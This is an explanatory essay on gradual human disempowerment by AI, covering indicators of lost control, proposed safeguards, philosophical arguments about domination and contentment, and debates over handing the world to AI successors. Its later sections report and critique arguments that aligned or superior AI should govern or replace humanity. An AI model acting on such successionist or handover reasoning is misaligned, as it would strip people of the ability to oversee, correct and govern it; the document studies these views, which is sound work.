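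Taken alone, the upload figure could overstate how far machines have taken over music, and the listening figure could understate how much people want machine-made songs. Deezer keeps fully AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations, so the listening figure depends on company policy as well as taste, and it could rise quickly if the policy changed. Neither figure includes songs that people write with AI's help or measures how far software decides which human musicians get heard.

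Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI writes most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This is one of the few published figures that bear on how much a leading AI company can do without people. But designing a new system and typing one sentence of instructions could both count as steering. The figure could also fall without any change in who makes the big decisions, for instance if AI began to make thousands of tiny corrections by itself. It also comes from the company itself, which has an interest in how people see its progress.

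Political indicators have a different problem, because a government could improve its score while people lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using the complexity of laws to gauge whether people can understand them, but an AI system could write clear laws that no member of parliament had any part in choosing. Researchers could instead compare policies with what voters say they want, but a close match would be falsely reassuring if AI had shaped what voters wanted.

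Several indicators together would be harder to misread than one. If employees' share of income fell, AI companies spent more on lobbying, and governments became less responsive to voters, each change might have an innocent explanation, but all three together would deserve an investigation. Kulveit and colleagues still consider it an open question how to distinguish AI that helps people do more from AI that displaces their influence.

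### How to tell when people have lost control

The right indicators also depend on what counts as a loss, and two papers from 2026 define it quite differently.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin and colleagues say that control requires goals to be attainable but not "a foregone conclusion". Suppose parliament sets a target of 3% growth, and the economy grows by 3%. If the AI systems would have produced 3% growth whatever parliament had chosen, parliament got what it wanted without controlling the outcome. To find out whether it had control, parliament would have to ask for something else, such as longer holidays and 1% growth, and see whether it got that.

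On their account, staying in control takes four things:

1. people can set goals and change them later;
2. they can see what is happening, decide what to do and intervene;
3. they have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way;
4. the people and systems they rely on have goals that fit well enough with theirs.

This list gives an inspector more to check than whether a human is still in charge. For example, three auditors who must review 10,000 AI decisions a day lack capacity, even if they have all the legal powers they need. A government can also fail to see what is happening because its figures arrive late or lack detail, as national income statistics do.

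Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without AI gaining any. Suppose companies use AI to send a million comments to a public consultation, and officials stop reading the comments. Citizens have lost a way to influence the government, but no AI system makes any more decisions than before. An indicator that tracked only AI's share of decisions would not show this loss.

Sienicki and Sienicki, in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use a much stricter standard and call disempowerment permanent only once people have no realistic way to regain their influence. In their account, AI first takes over important decisions, then people's ability to act weakens, and finally the means of recovery disappear. Each step needs its own evidence, so proof that AI writes every budget would establish only the first step.

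They also describe a gap between what AI can do and people's capacity to control it:

*G* = *C*(AI) − *C*(control)

Here *C*(AI) stands for the AI capabilities that have serious consequences, and *C*(control) for the combined ability of developers, governments and others to understand, monitor and interrupt AI. Neither has an agreed scale. Even if both did, the trend in the gap between them wouldn't be enough to show whether people had too little control. The gap could grow without becoming dangerous if people had started with more control than they needed, and a gap that stayed the same for years might already be dangerous.

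Neither definition makes a very good alarm by itself. Chin and colleagues think the potential for losing control, as they define it, has existed for a long time, so an alarm based on their definition might go off too often. One based on Sienicki and Sienicki's definition might go off too late, because people could be sure that recovery was impossible only after trying everything and failing.

A more useful warning would come from testing people's ability to take decisions back while they still have it. The ministry could ask a team to write a budget every year without its usual AI system, then publish how long the team took and how independent economists rated the result. If the team needed six weeks one year and ten months a few years later, the country would know that this ability was fading, even if the official budgets kept getting better.

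### Keeping a way back

Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no one had "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. The proposals so far would mostly help people see a loss sooner or undo it more easily.

One idea is to give people truthful AI advisers, which Davidson expects would warn leaders who are about to lose control. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would argue for people's interests and be fast enough to keep up with the systems replacing people. The retired nurse's delegate could discover that the drafting system had cut her pension, find a thousand other pensioners in the same position and write their appeal within hours.

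The main weakness is that people would need advisers most on subjects where they couldn't check the advice. A delegate that wrongly told the nurse her pension cut was fair would sound as sensible as one that was right. Advisers from rival companies could check each other, but they would miss any mistakes they shared from being trained on the same material. A nurse who wins every appeal through her delegate may also get her money back without learning to challenge a decision herself.

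People could also keep practising important skills. Hospitals could have doctors do some examinations without AI, and ministries could hold the yearly budget exercise. Practice would help people notice a loss too, because someone who still writes budgets is more likely to spot a strange one.

Practising without AI becomes harder to justify as AI improves. A hospital that switched off a very good AI so that staff could practise would miss illnesses the AI could have found, and managers would have to explain this to patients. Workers may not want to practise either. Some programmers refused to join a METR study that required them to do tasks without AI.

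Occasional practice may also not be enough. In Sahoo's model, officials who delegate every decision but practise every year still lose 8% of their capacity to challenge AI annually, so it halves in a little over eight years, compared with just under four without practice. The 8% rate is an assumption, but exercises plausibly can't fully replace doing the job.

Governments could also make sure people can contest and undo AI's decisions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, limit what AI may do alone and restrict its ownership of assets. They would also hold AI to high standards of clarity, so that people could understand what it does in fields such as law and science. A country could go further and make every transfer of decisions to AI expire after five years unless parliament renewed it. Judging by the polls, rules like these would probably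 be popular.

Unfortunately, such rules sacrifice the most value where they matter most. If AI could run the power grid much better than people, a rule that kept people in charge would mean higher bills and more blackouts. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and countries without the rule might become richer and more powerful. They expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps unless many countries adopt them together. Companies could also obey the letter of the law by paying someone to approve decisions she had no time to read. A right to undo decisions would then be of little use, because she wouldn't know which ones to undo.

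In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The public commitment to human agency gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to if, for example, its models encouraged people to stop thinking for themselves.

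OpenAI can rewrite the document at any time, but a more basic weakness is that it describes how models should behave, and gradual disempowerment can happen even if they behave well. The insurer's AI could respect the manager's agency, explain every option honestly and leave each choice to her, and she could still freely choose to replace all 400 claims handlers.

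## Would subordination be bad if people were content?

Suppose human primacy ends as well as it could. The retired nurse in the comfortable country has her pension, her garden, her choir and her grandchildren. Nobody will ever take these away, and she is as happy as she looks. Whether anything is still wrong depends partly on what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers have three main kinds of theory about that.

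Hedonists think only pleasure and pain count. On this view, if the nurse enjoys her days as much as she would in a country that people ran, she has lost nothing. A hedonist might want to hide the truth from her if it would upset her, which is how Asimov's Machines reasoned.

Desire-satisfaction theorists think that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* distinguishes a standard version of this theory, which requires the world to match her desires, from a subjective version, which requires only that she believe it does. Suppose the nurse wants people to govern her country and wrongly thinks they do. She is worse off on the standard version, even if she never finds out, but not on the subjective one. If she doesn't care who governs, she is no worse off on either version.

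Objective-list theorists think that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Their lists differ, but commonly include friendship, knowledge and achievement. The nurse has friends, but she may be badly mistaken about how her country works, and if self-government belongs on the list, she lacks that too. A say in the direction of civilisation would be an odd item to include, since hardly anyone has ever had a noticeable say in it.

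People can also wrong someone without making her life worse. If a neighbour secretly reads the nurse's diary and never tells anyone, she may be no worse off, but most people would say he has wronged her. The best-known argument against living under kindly machines is of this sort, because it concerns what the machines could do to people, however people felt about it.

### A kind master

In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, as saying that once computers got control, people would survive only as long as the computers allowed it, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

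Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even the lucky outcome would be a disaster. Many people who worry about superintelligent AI hope to make it friendly, so that it will always look after humanity. Sparrow thinks this misses the point, and he uses Philip Pettit's account of domination to explain why. On that account, one party dominates another to the extent that it

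1. has the capacity to interfere
2. on an arbitrary basis
3. in choices that the other is in a position to make.

Interference is arbitrary when the one interfering doesn't have to respect the other's interests as the other sees them. A dog may be free to roam the house, but only because its owner allows it. A kind owner may interfere less often, but he still has the power to interfere whenever he likes.

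Sparrow considers several ways that people might stay free under a superintelligent AI. A friendly AI might interfere only when this was good for people, but a benevolent dictator might do the same and would still be a dictator. The AI might instead ask people what they wanted and carry out their decisions, like a civil service. Sparrow replies that a government has to be "hostage to reason". It must give people its reasons, and they must be able to stop it if they aren't convinced, in the last resort by overthrowing it. People who fear superintelligent AI assume that it could defeat any attempt to stop it. So even if it listened to everyone, people would be free only as long as it chose to keep listening.

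Sparrow thinks engineers would have to make the AI unable to turn on people, not just unwilling to. He doubts that they could build such a limit into something much cleverer than they are. If they did fix its motives permanently, any mistake they had made about people's interests would also be permanent. He concludes that people who take superintelligence seriously should reconsider whether to do the research at all.

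Pettit's usual remedy for domination is to reform the institution responsible, for example by replacing its officials or narrowing their powers. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) supports Sparrow by arguing that this remedy "loses its target" when the domination comes from a gap in ability. Unelected institutions can be acceptable today because the people they answer to are still able to monitor and overrule them.

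Sparrow's argument is weaker on how much the loss of freedom matters. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) distinguishes two reasons to worry about someone's power over you. The first is that they might use it, which matters more if they are likely to. The second is that they have it at all, which matters however unlikely they are to use it. Much of the horror of being a pet comes from the first, since an owner may get bored or move house. If the chance of the AI turning on people were one in a trillion, only the second reason would remain. Sparrow says the benefits would have to be "spectacular indeed" to justify the loss of freedom, but ending most diseases would be spectacular. He also allows that people should perhaps agree to become pets in some circumstances. So he has shown that a friendly superintelligence would have a serious drawback, but he needs a further argument to show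 that it would be a disaster.

It is also unclear who the master would be in a gradual handover. Sparrow imagines one superintelligent agent, whereas the comfortable country has thousands of separate systems. Critics of Pettit argue that his theory makes everyone permanently unfree, because your neighbours could always gang up on you. Lovett and Pettit reject this argument in *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2019). In his later paper, Pettit explains that the possibility of a gang forming doesn't mean that a gang with the power to interfere already exists, and that an agent can't dominate without knowing about its power. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) reports a more radical argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who think that algorithms can't dominate anyone because they have no will of their own, though they can pass on the will of the people who made them.

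On these views, the nurse might have no master. She still couldn't change anything about how her country works, so domination explains only part of what she has lost.

### Looking a machine in the eye

Pettit proposes an "eyeball test" for whether people are free. In a free society, citizens can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. Sparrow expects people to fail this test with a superintelligent AI. They would try to please it, as cats and dogs try to please their owners, and would worry about how it might respond when they made plans.

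Sparrow's version of the test shows whether people *feel* dominated. It can show whether they actually are dominated only if people usually have an accurate sense of their relationships, which Sparrow openly assumes. An unnoticed loss of influence would make that assumption false. The nurse passes the test because she isn't afraid of the system that handles her pension. She is often rude to it, and it always replies politely.

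In Pettit's own, stricter version, freedom depends on whether another's power gives someone good *reason* for fear, not on how timid or brave they are. He adds that people may learn only afterwards that someone had power over them. The nurse may therefore fail this test while feeling at ease. But this version is much harder to use, because an observer can't just watch how people behave around AI and has to find out what it could do to them and who could stop it.

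Pettit contrasts his view with that of the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who thinks ranking below another person is the worse evil. Kolodny calls this "subordination", in a narrower sense than the one used here, because both parties have to be human and the weaker one has to register the other's greater power. So no AI could subordinate the nurse in his sense. He suggests that our dislike of inferiority is a legacy of the pecking orders of other social animals. If he is right, people may mind an AI master less than a human one, just as many people would rather lose at chess to a computer than to someone they know.

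### Would the same argument count against God?

Not everyone minds the idea of being a pet. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, has said that people want to be "the family pet". Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, doesn't go that far, but he thinks Sparrow's argument proves too much. He sets it out roughly like this:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If so, we should not want anything to dominate us.
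3. A friendly superintelligent AI would dominate us.
4. So we should not want one to exist.

Luck then replaces the AI with God. A perfectly good God could still interfere whenever it seemed best, nobody could overthrow God, and nobody could look God in the eye as an equal. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God doesn't exist. Many believers would find this absurd, and so would atheists who wish God existed.

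Luck rejects the first premise, at least as a demand for complete freedom. He imagines two futures in which humanity grows rich and decadent with the help of friendly AI, then decides to protect its luxury by attacking alien civilisations. In the first, the AI can't act against human interests, and people destroy or enslave all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against those interests, and it stops them. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though the AI dominates people in it. He concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much as they can have under a power that would interfere only when that was right. He uses parenting as an everyday example. Following the philosopher Anca Gheaus, he argues that parents should have some unchecked power over their children, because removing it would damage the children's care and their closeness to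 their parents.

The comparison with God won't persuade people who are happy to accept its conclusion, such as the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who has written that he hopes there is no God. And God is good by definition, while engineers would have to make an AI good and then find out whether they had succeeded. Luck admits he isn't particularly confident that a superintelligent AI would be the right kind of agent.

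His examples also justify less power than the AI in the comfortable country has. An AI that stepped in once in a thousand years to prevent a genocide would still leave people to write their own budgets. Parents normally lose their power when the child grows up, and few people would call a mother kind if she kept her son from growing up so that she could go on looking after him.

### Passengers

In *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, John Danaher worries more about what people would stop doing than about what AI could do to them. A moral agent can take responsibility for its actions. A moral patient can be harmed or benefited but doesn't take charge of its own life. Adults are normally both, while a newborn is only a patient. Danaher thinks AI would lead people to use their capacity for agency less and less rather than destroy it, and he compares it to a muscle that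 wastes away without exercise.

Losing one outlet for agency needn't matter much. Someone who no longer drives can put the effort into something else. Danaher's fear is that people will lose all the main outlets together:

- **Work.** People provide for others through their jobs and develop virtues there. A basic income would replace the wages but turn people into recipients.
- **Government.** Officials will still sign decisions. But one who refuses a family benefits because an algorithm suspects fraud, and who can't follow or question its reasoning, is only a "rubber stamp".
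- **Personal life.** AI assistants will choose people's partners, plan their exercise and coax them into doing it.

The end point resembles the Pixar film *WALL-E*, in which people ride around a spaceship in motorised chairs while robots bring them food and entertainment. The robots seem to care about their passengers, and the passengers don't complain. Such contentment is part of what worries Danaher. He argues that liberal societies give people rights largely because people can run their own lives, so those rights may come to seem less important if people stop doing so.

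Berman Chan, in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity*, thinks Danaher has left out two steps. First, Danaher assumes that AI will be friendly, but a hostile AI would either provoke people into fighting back, which takes plenty of agency, or kill them. That objection doesn't apply if people are safe and well treated. Chan's second and better objection is that Danaher shows AI assistants will tempt people to hand over their personal decisions, but not that most people will give in. Chan points out that many readers of Robert Nozick's story about an "experience machine", which offers a lifetime of wonderful but unreal experiences, say they would refuse to plug in.

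Refusing one large offer is easier than refusing thousands of small ones, though. A driver who follows directions every day can forget the way home without ever choosing to. People also may not be good at predicting how much they will rely on AI. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, people used it for simple tasks more often than a similar group had predicted.

Danaher's case has another gap, which is that people can exercise moral agency without any influence over civilisation. The nurse does so when she decides whether to forgive her sister, teaches her grandson to swim and talks two angry sopranos out of leaving the choir. Most people in history had no say in how their country was run, but they were still responsible for many things. The loss of human primacy would make people passive only if AI also took over their private lives, which is the part they can most easily resist by themselves.

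### Happy slaves

Joshua Krook's *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) also assumes an AI that acts in humanity's best interests. In this scenario, the AI makes better decisions than people do, so anyone who insists on choosing for themselves ends up worse off. People therefore gradually let it choose their jobs, partners and politicians. Krook argues that no reward could adequately compensate for this loss of autonomy.

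Krook supports this with the example of the "happy slave". Defenders of slavery in the American South, such as George Fitzhugh and James Henry Hammond, claimed that slaves were content and well looked after. Some Northern visitors who heard slaves singing in the fields agreed. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered, "Slaves sing most when they are most unhappy." Krook concludes that people without freedom can't be truly happy.

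This doesn't follow. Douglass explained that visitors had mistaken misery for contentment, which leaves open what to think of real contentment. The example works better if we imagine, against the historical evidence, that Fitzhugh was right about how slaves felt. Slavery would still have been wrong, so people's happiness isn't enough to justify someone's power over them. But the wrong has a lot to do with what owners could do, such as selling a man's children whenever they liked. Nobody owns the nurse or her grandchildren. The slavery example therefore supports an objection to unchecked power, much like Sparrow's, rather than Krook's claim that nothing could make up for lost autonomy.

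Krook also compares life under a wise AI to a conservatorship, in which a court puts a guardian in charge of someone's affairs. Britney Spears's father controlled her money, work and daily schedule under one from 2008 to 2021, until she told a judge, "I just want my life back." Her case shows how awful it can be when someone else makes all your decisions, but because she hated it, we can't learn much from it about people who are content.

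Krook's claim that nothing can compensate for a loss of autonomy is hard to accept for smaller losses. He cites a study in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Someone who gave up driving for that added safety might feel well compensated. She might change her mind if, as in his example, the car wouldn't take her to her best friend's birthday party because it was raining. Krook says it is unclear where to draw the line, but if there is one, some losses of autonomy must be worth it.

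### The fox and the grapes

Contentment can also be suspect because of how it came about. In *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter of a book first published in 1983, Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox has an *adaptive preference*, meaning he has adjusted his wants to what he can get. If only satisfied wants matter, keeping the grapes from him does no harm, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he thinks he can't have them, so his preference would be an odd reason to keep them from him.

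Similarly, 90% of people in the comfortable country might tell a pollster that they have no wish to govern it. If they lost that wish because they had lost the chance to govern, their answers do little to justify the arrangement.

Elster objects that such preferences aren't autonomous. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, distinguishes this from the concern of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum that people who are used to deprivation may say they are satisfied, which hides how badly off they are. Sen cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health. Only 2.5% of widows did, although they were one of the most deprived groups in the region. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh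 without reliable clean water who didn't seem angry about it until a government programme showed them they could expect better. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* calls adaptive preferences a widely voiced reason for rejecting the idea that well-being is just happiness.

In these cases an outsider can check what people say against evidence such as their weight or the state of their water. But the nurse is healthy and well fed, so a critic who calls her deprived must first show that people need a say in how their society is run, which is the point in dispute.

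Critics can also be too quick to dismiss what people want. The philosopher Serene Khader warns against treating people with adaptive preferences as though they couldn't think for themselves. A mother who gives her sons the best food may know that she is hungry, and may have worked out that she will depend on them when she is old. Telling her that her preference isn't really her own would be insulting, and she would still need their support. Donald Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and that the way to tell is to ask how the person herself appraises them. A man who can't play football after losing a leg, takes up chess and is glad he did isn't deceiving himself. Even Elster opens his chapter with the Alcoholics Anonymous prayer for the serenity to accept what one can't change.

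Bruckner's test suits people who know what has happened. If the nurse understands that AI runs her country, thinks it over and is glad, others have a strong reason to respect her view, unless the AI talked her into it. But if she has never noticed the change, she can't have judged it, and her contentment rests on a mistake about her situation. The respectful response is to tell her, offer her a real say and see whether she takes it.

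### Would people leave the machine?

If she never finds out, she never feels the loss. Nozick's experience machine is the standard test of whether such a loss can matter. The machine can make you feel that you are writing a great poem or bringing about world peace, and once inside you forget that you plugged in. If only experiences matter, you should plug in. Nozick thought most people would refuse, and he called plugging in "a kind of suicide" (New Statesman, 2025). For decades many philosophers thought the thought experiment was enough to refute hedonism.

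Then researchers began to vary the question, and the answers changed a great deal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy and Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, report these results:

| What researchers asked | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|
| Would you plug in? (Nozick's 1974 version) | 16% |
| Would you plug in? (a shorter version) | 29% |
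| Would you take a pill with similar effects on how you feel? | 53% |
| Should a stranger who has already spent half his life in the machine plug in for good? | 55% |
| You are already in the machine, and your real life is nothing like the life you know. Would you stay? | 59% |
| You are already in the machine, and in reality you are in prison. Would you stay? | 87% |

The last two come from studies by Felipe De Brigard, who also told some students that they were really millionaire artists in Monaco, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education. When he told students nothing about their real lives, about 46% chose to stay. The 87% should be treated with caution because it comes from a group of 24 students, 3 of whom chose to leave. The encyclopedia reports that only 13% would leave the machine, without mentioning the prison. But the general pattern has held up. FORRT's *If you like it,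 does it matter if it's real?* lists a successful replication from 2018, and 71% chose to stay in a similar test by Basil Smith, whose participants weren't all students.

A preference for what one already has explains these results better than a love of reality does. Some refusals are also poor evidence that people value reality. About a third of the people who turned down Nozick's machine in Dan Weijers's study ignored the rules of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might break down, and others refused because their families needed them. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, argues that such biases undermine Nozick's conclusion. Weijers is more cautious. He thinks his question about the stranger is the fairest, and that the nearly even split in answers to it isn't strong evidence either way.

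One of his comparisons concerns autonomy. In an earlier version, the stranger really made his own decisions inside the machine, and 60% of 124 students said he should plug in. In the later version, he only felt as if he was making them, and 55% said he should plug in. If people cared a great deal about the difference between having autonomy and seeming to have it, the gap should have been bigger. However, Weijers tested different students in different years, and few of them may have noticed the wording that changed.

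The machine is a rather poor model of the comfortable country, because the nurse's grandchildren and their affection are real. Shelly Kagan's example of a deceived businessman comes closer. He dies happy, believing that his family loved him and his colleagues respected him, when they were pretending for their own gain. Most people think his life went worse than that of a man who had the same experiences but really was loved and respected. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral judgements distort such comparisons, since a real life usually does more good for others than a fake one. But the businessman did as much for his family as the other man did for his, so their explanation fits his case less well.

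If the businessman lost something, so has the nurse who votes in the mistaken belief that this helps decide how her country is run. But both of them are deceived, and people could be subordinate to AI without being deceived about it. If the nurse knows that AI decides and is happy with that, the businessman's case gives us no reason to pity her.

The experiments also suggest that people would judge the comfortable country differently depending on where they started. People today might well refuse to move there, and people who had grown up there might refuse to leave. Each group could be attached to the life it knows. If the nurse's grandchildren turned down an offer to govern themselves, their refusal, like our own reluctance to live as they do, would be only weak evidence about whether they had lost anything.

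## Whose values decide whether the change is a loss?

To call a change a loss is to claim that someone used to have something and that it was worth having. A man who loses his fear of dogs, for example, isn't worse off. If people direct 5% of an economy that their grandparents directed entirely, their share has clearly fallen, but that is a loss only if the larger share was worth keeping.

Words like "subordinate" and "diminished" also contain judgements. Toddlers are subordinate, in that they can't contest the arrangements they live under, but nobody pities them for it. Calling humanity "diminished" assumes that someone knows what size it should be. Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, objected to "disempowerment" for this reason in a 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. He said the word covers both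 a world where people get less than 1% of all income but live very well, and a much worse one. He thinks the first is acceptable and more or less what AI will bring by default. Distinguishing relative from absolute disempowerment separates these two worlds, but it doesn't settle whether Barnett is right about the first.

### Governing badly, but by ourselves

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson supports handing decisions to aligned AI if it makes better ones. He thinks what matters is whether decisions are good for people, or are what people would have wanted, and that selfish and incompetent humans often make decisions that are neither. People who hand over decisions to such an AI would get more of what they want, so he thinks their effective control could increase. Once there is strong evidence that AI is deeply aligned, he thinks keeping people in charge would be like letting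 a ten-year-old make big decisions.

This argument is hard to dismiss when lives are at stake. Suppose 3,000 patients a year die on waiting lists managed by officials, and 300 would die if AI managed the lists. A minister who keeps the officials because she values self-government owes an explanation to the families of the 2,700 patients who would otherwise have lived.

The comparison with a child works best where people lack knowledge, as when a ten-year-old doesn't know what a mortgage is. But members of parliament arguing about whether to clear a forest may agree on all the facts and still disagree, because some care more about jobs and others about wildlife. AI could tell them exactly how many jobs and birds are involved, but it couldn't settle the argument by being aligned with people, because the people disagree.

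By late 2026, people who build AI were disputing this question. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with someone at a big AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He didn't prefer this, but saw no other option and thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would ask a godlike AI to "arrange the world as you see fit" once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Connor Williams (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that Teslo estimates 30–40% of the AI safety community supports such a handover. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has denied that he or the company supports one.

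Some people accept a handover only because they think the alternatives are worse. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that every other plan he knows of, except not building superintelligent AI at all, is at least as bad or would fail. Someone can make this judgement about what is possible and still think that losing control would be terrible.

Teslo asks how anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent, and at what point most of humanity would get to consent. A referendum would only partly answer the second question, because if the handover were permanent, today's voters would also be giving away the influence of people not yet born. John Stuart Mill argued that freedom does not include the right to sell oneself into slavery, and a generation has even less right to give up its descendants' freedom.

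The classic reply to Davidson comes from people who lived under colonial rule. Manuel Quezon, who became president of the Philippines in 1935 while it was still an American territory, said he would rather have a government run like hell by Filipinos than one run like heaven by Americans. His reason was that Filipinos could always change a bad Filipino government. This is a point about what self-government secures, although the remark alone sounds like a claim that self-government matters in itself. The reason would not apply to a government that was guaranteed never to need changing.

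Even if AI governs well, something might be missing. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, describes a friend who had never speedrun *Pokémon Blue* but asked Claude to optimise a software-assisted attempt to finish the game as fast as possible. After a couple of days of prompting, he had a world record. The run was better than anything he could have made himself, but he hadn't done what earlier record-holders did. Similarly, a country that AI governs well has good laws, but its citizens didn't work them out by arguing with each other.

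Self-government seems to have some value in itself, since people value doing many things themselves even when someone else could do them better. But lives depend on how well waiting lists are run, which isn't true of a hobby like speedrunning video games. Anyone who values self-government for its own sake has to decide how many of the 2,700 patients it is worth, and I doubt many people would say all of them. Davidson's argument gives the minister a strong reason to let AI run the waiting lists, but much less reason to make the arrangement permanent, because most of the benefit would come without that.

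### What happened to the duke's great-granddaughter

Davidson argues that people could lose control and be better off. Barnett argues that they could lose most of their share of wealth and power and have nothing to complain about. Beren Millidge used the decline of Europe's landowners to predict that people would lose control of the economy. In a January 2025 reply to Kulveit and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett used the aristocracy's decline to argue that such a change might be good.

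Barnett gives two reasons why people don't generally regret the aristocracy's loss of power. The economy grew, so individual aristocrats didn't necessarily become worse off. And most other people, whose agency also deserved respect, gained from industry. He thinks both reasons could apply to AI. People and AI systems with different goals could both benefit from trading with each other, and the AI systems might also have interests that count.

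Ian Turner, another forum member, asked what people could still trade if machines did nearly everything better. Barnett answered that people would own land, businesses and investments, and could live off them as pensioners do. Turner then asked whether AI systems would earn higher returns and eventually own all the capital. AI systems might, but people could still get richer every year while their share shrank. Barnett already accepts a shrinking share, so Turner's objection weakens his argument only if people need a minimum share of something scarce, such as land.

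Turner also doubted that the law would bind superintelligent AI, and asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitats. Barnett had pointed out that any individual is already far weaker than everyone else combined, yet the law protects them. But the law protects individuals largely because everyone else wants the same protection. People support laws against burglary, for example, because they could be burgled too. AI systems might want property law for their own dealings and extend it to people, or they might find it convenient to leave people out.

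This part of the disagreement is about facts, not values. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* predicts that people probably wouldn't survive for long once AI controlled the future and a growing share of its resources. Barnett wouldn't welcome that outcome either. He and his critics disagree about how safe people would be with only a small share of those resources.

Even if people were perfectly safe, the comparison with the duke's great-granddaughter would be incomplete. She has lost the estate and the right to tell the village what to do, but she still has one vote, like everyone else. People under AI might go from being equals to having no say, which is closer to what happened to colonised peoples. Most of us approve of the aristocracy's loss of privilege because it ended an unfair arrangement, and that reason doesn't apply to people losing their say under AI.

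Giving each voter one vote is a good rule when nobody can manufacture voters, but AI systems can be copied. This is a problem for one reply Barnett could make, that AI systems might have one vote each, so that people would be an ordinary minority in a democracy. A company could outvote the population of France by starting 70 million copies of its best model in an afternoon.

Barnett's second reason also depends on whether AI systems can benefit from what people lose. The aristocrats' loss was a gain for farmhands and weavers, who could enjoy it. If AI systems feel nothing and have no interests, no one gains the share that people lose.

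### Heirs

Successionists think AIs would matter in their own right, and that they should inherit the world or would at least be acceptable heirs. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, called intelligent machines our "mind children" in a 1988 book. He thought humanity should give its machine descendants every advantage and then bow out, as parents do. He expected people to have a comfortable retirement first, and in *Robot* (1999) he suggested that taxes on automated companies could pay everyone a pension.

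Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, a method that trains AI through rewards, gives an argument from inevitability. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, he reasons roughly like this:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

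Sutton concludes that AI, or people whom AI has enhanced, will succeed humanity. The fourth step of his argument is weaker than it looks, because the cleverest people rarely run countries, though a much larger gap in intelligence might matter more. Even if every step is right, the argument shows only that succession will happen, not that people should welcome it or stop trying to delay it. Sutton needs a separate reason to welcome it, and he gives one in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), saying that humanity's understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans." In the same article, Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, accuses people who think this way of "playing dice with humanity's future" and says that it should be a crime.

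Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, goes further and thinks humanity has a duty to create a superior species and step aside, according to Shapiro's *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026). He values something he calls "potentia", which Shapiro understands as the spark of life. Faggella wants humanity replaced only by a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them, and he held an invitation-only symposium on the idea in New York in September 2025. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied that Carson was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

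Faggella's argument depends on what "superior" means. A chess program is better at chess than any person, but nobody owes it anything. If greater ability gave someone a greater claim on the future, a brilliant physicist would have a greater claim than a plumber, and most people reject this. Successionists can reply that the gap between people and a worthy successor would be more like the gap between mice and people, and most of us do put people before mice. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because few people who put humans first think that mice had a duty to make way for them.

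A successionist doesn't need to rank beings by a single quality, though. One commenter on *Alignment and Succession* agrees that trying to maximise some formula for value would be a mistake, and compares improving the world to improving a forest. He would be delighted by a better forest and willing to replace many poorer ones with it, but wouldn't want it everywhere, because variety is valuable too. This milder view is easier to sympathise with, and much easier to reconcile with people keeping a place of their own.

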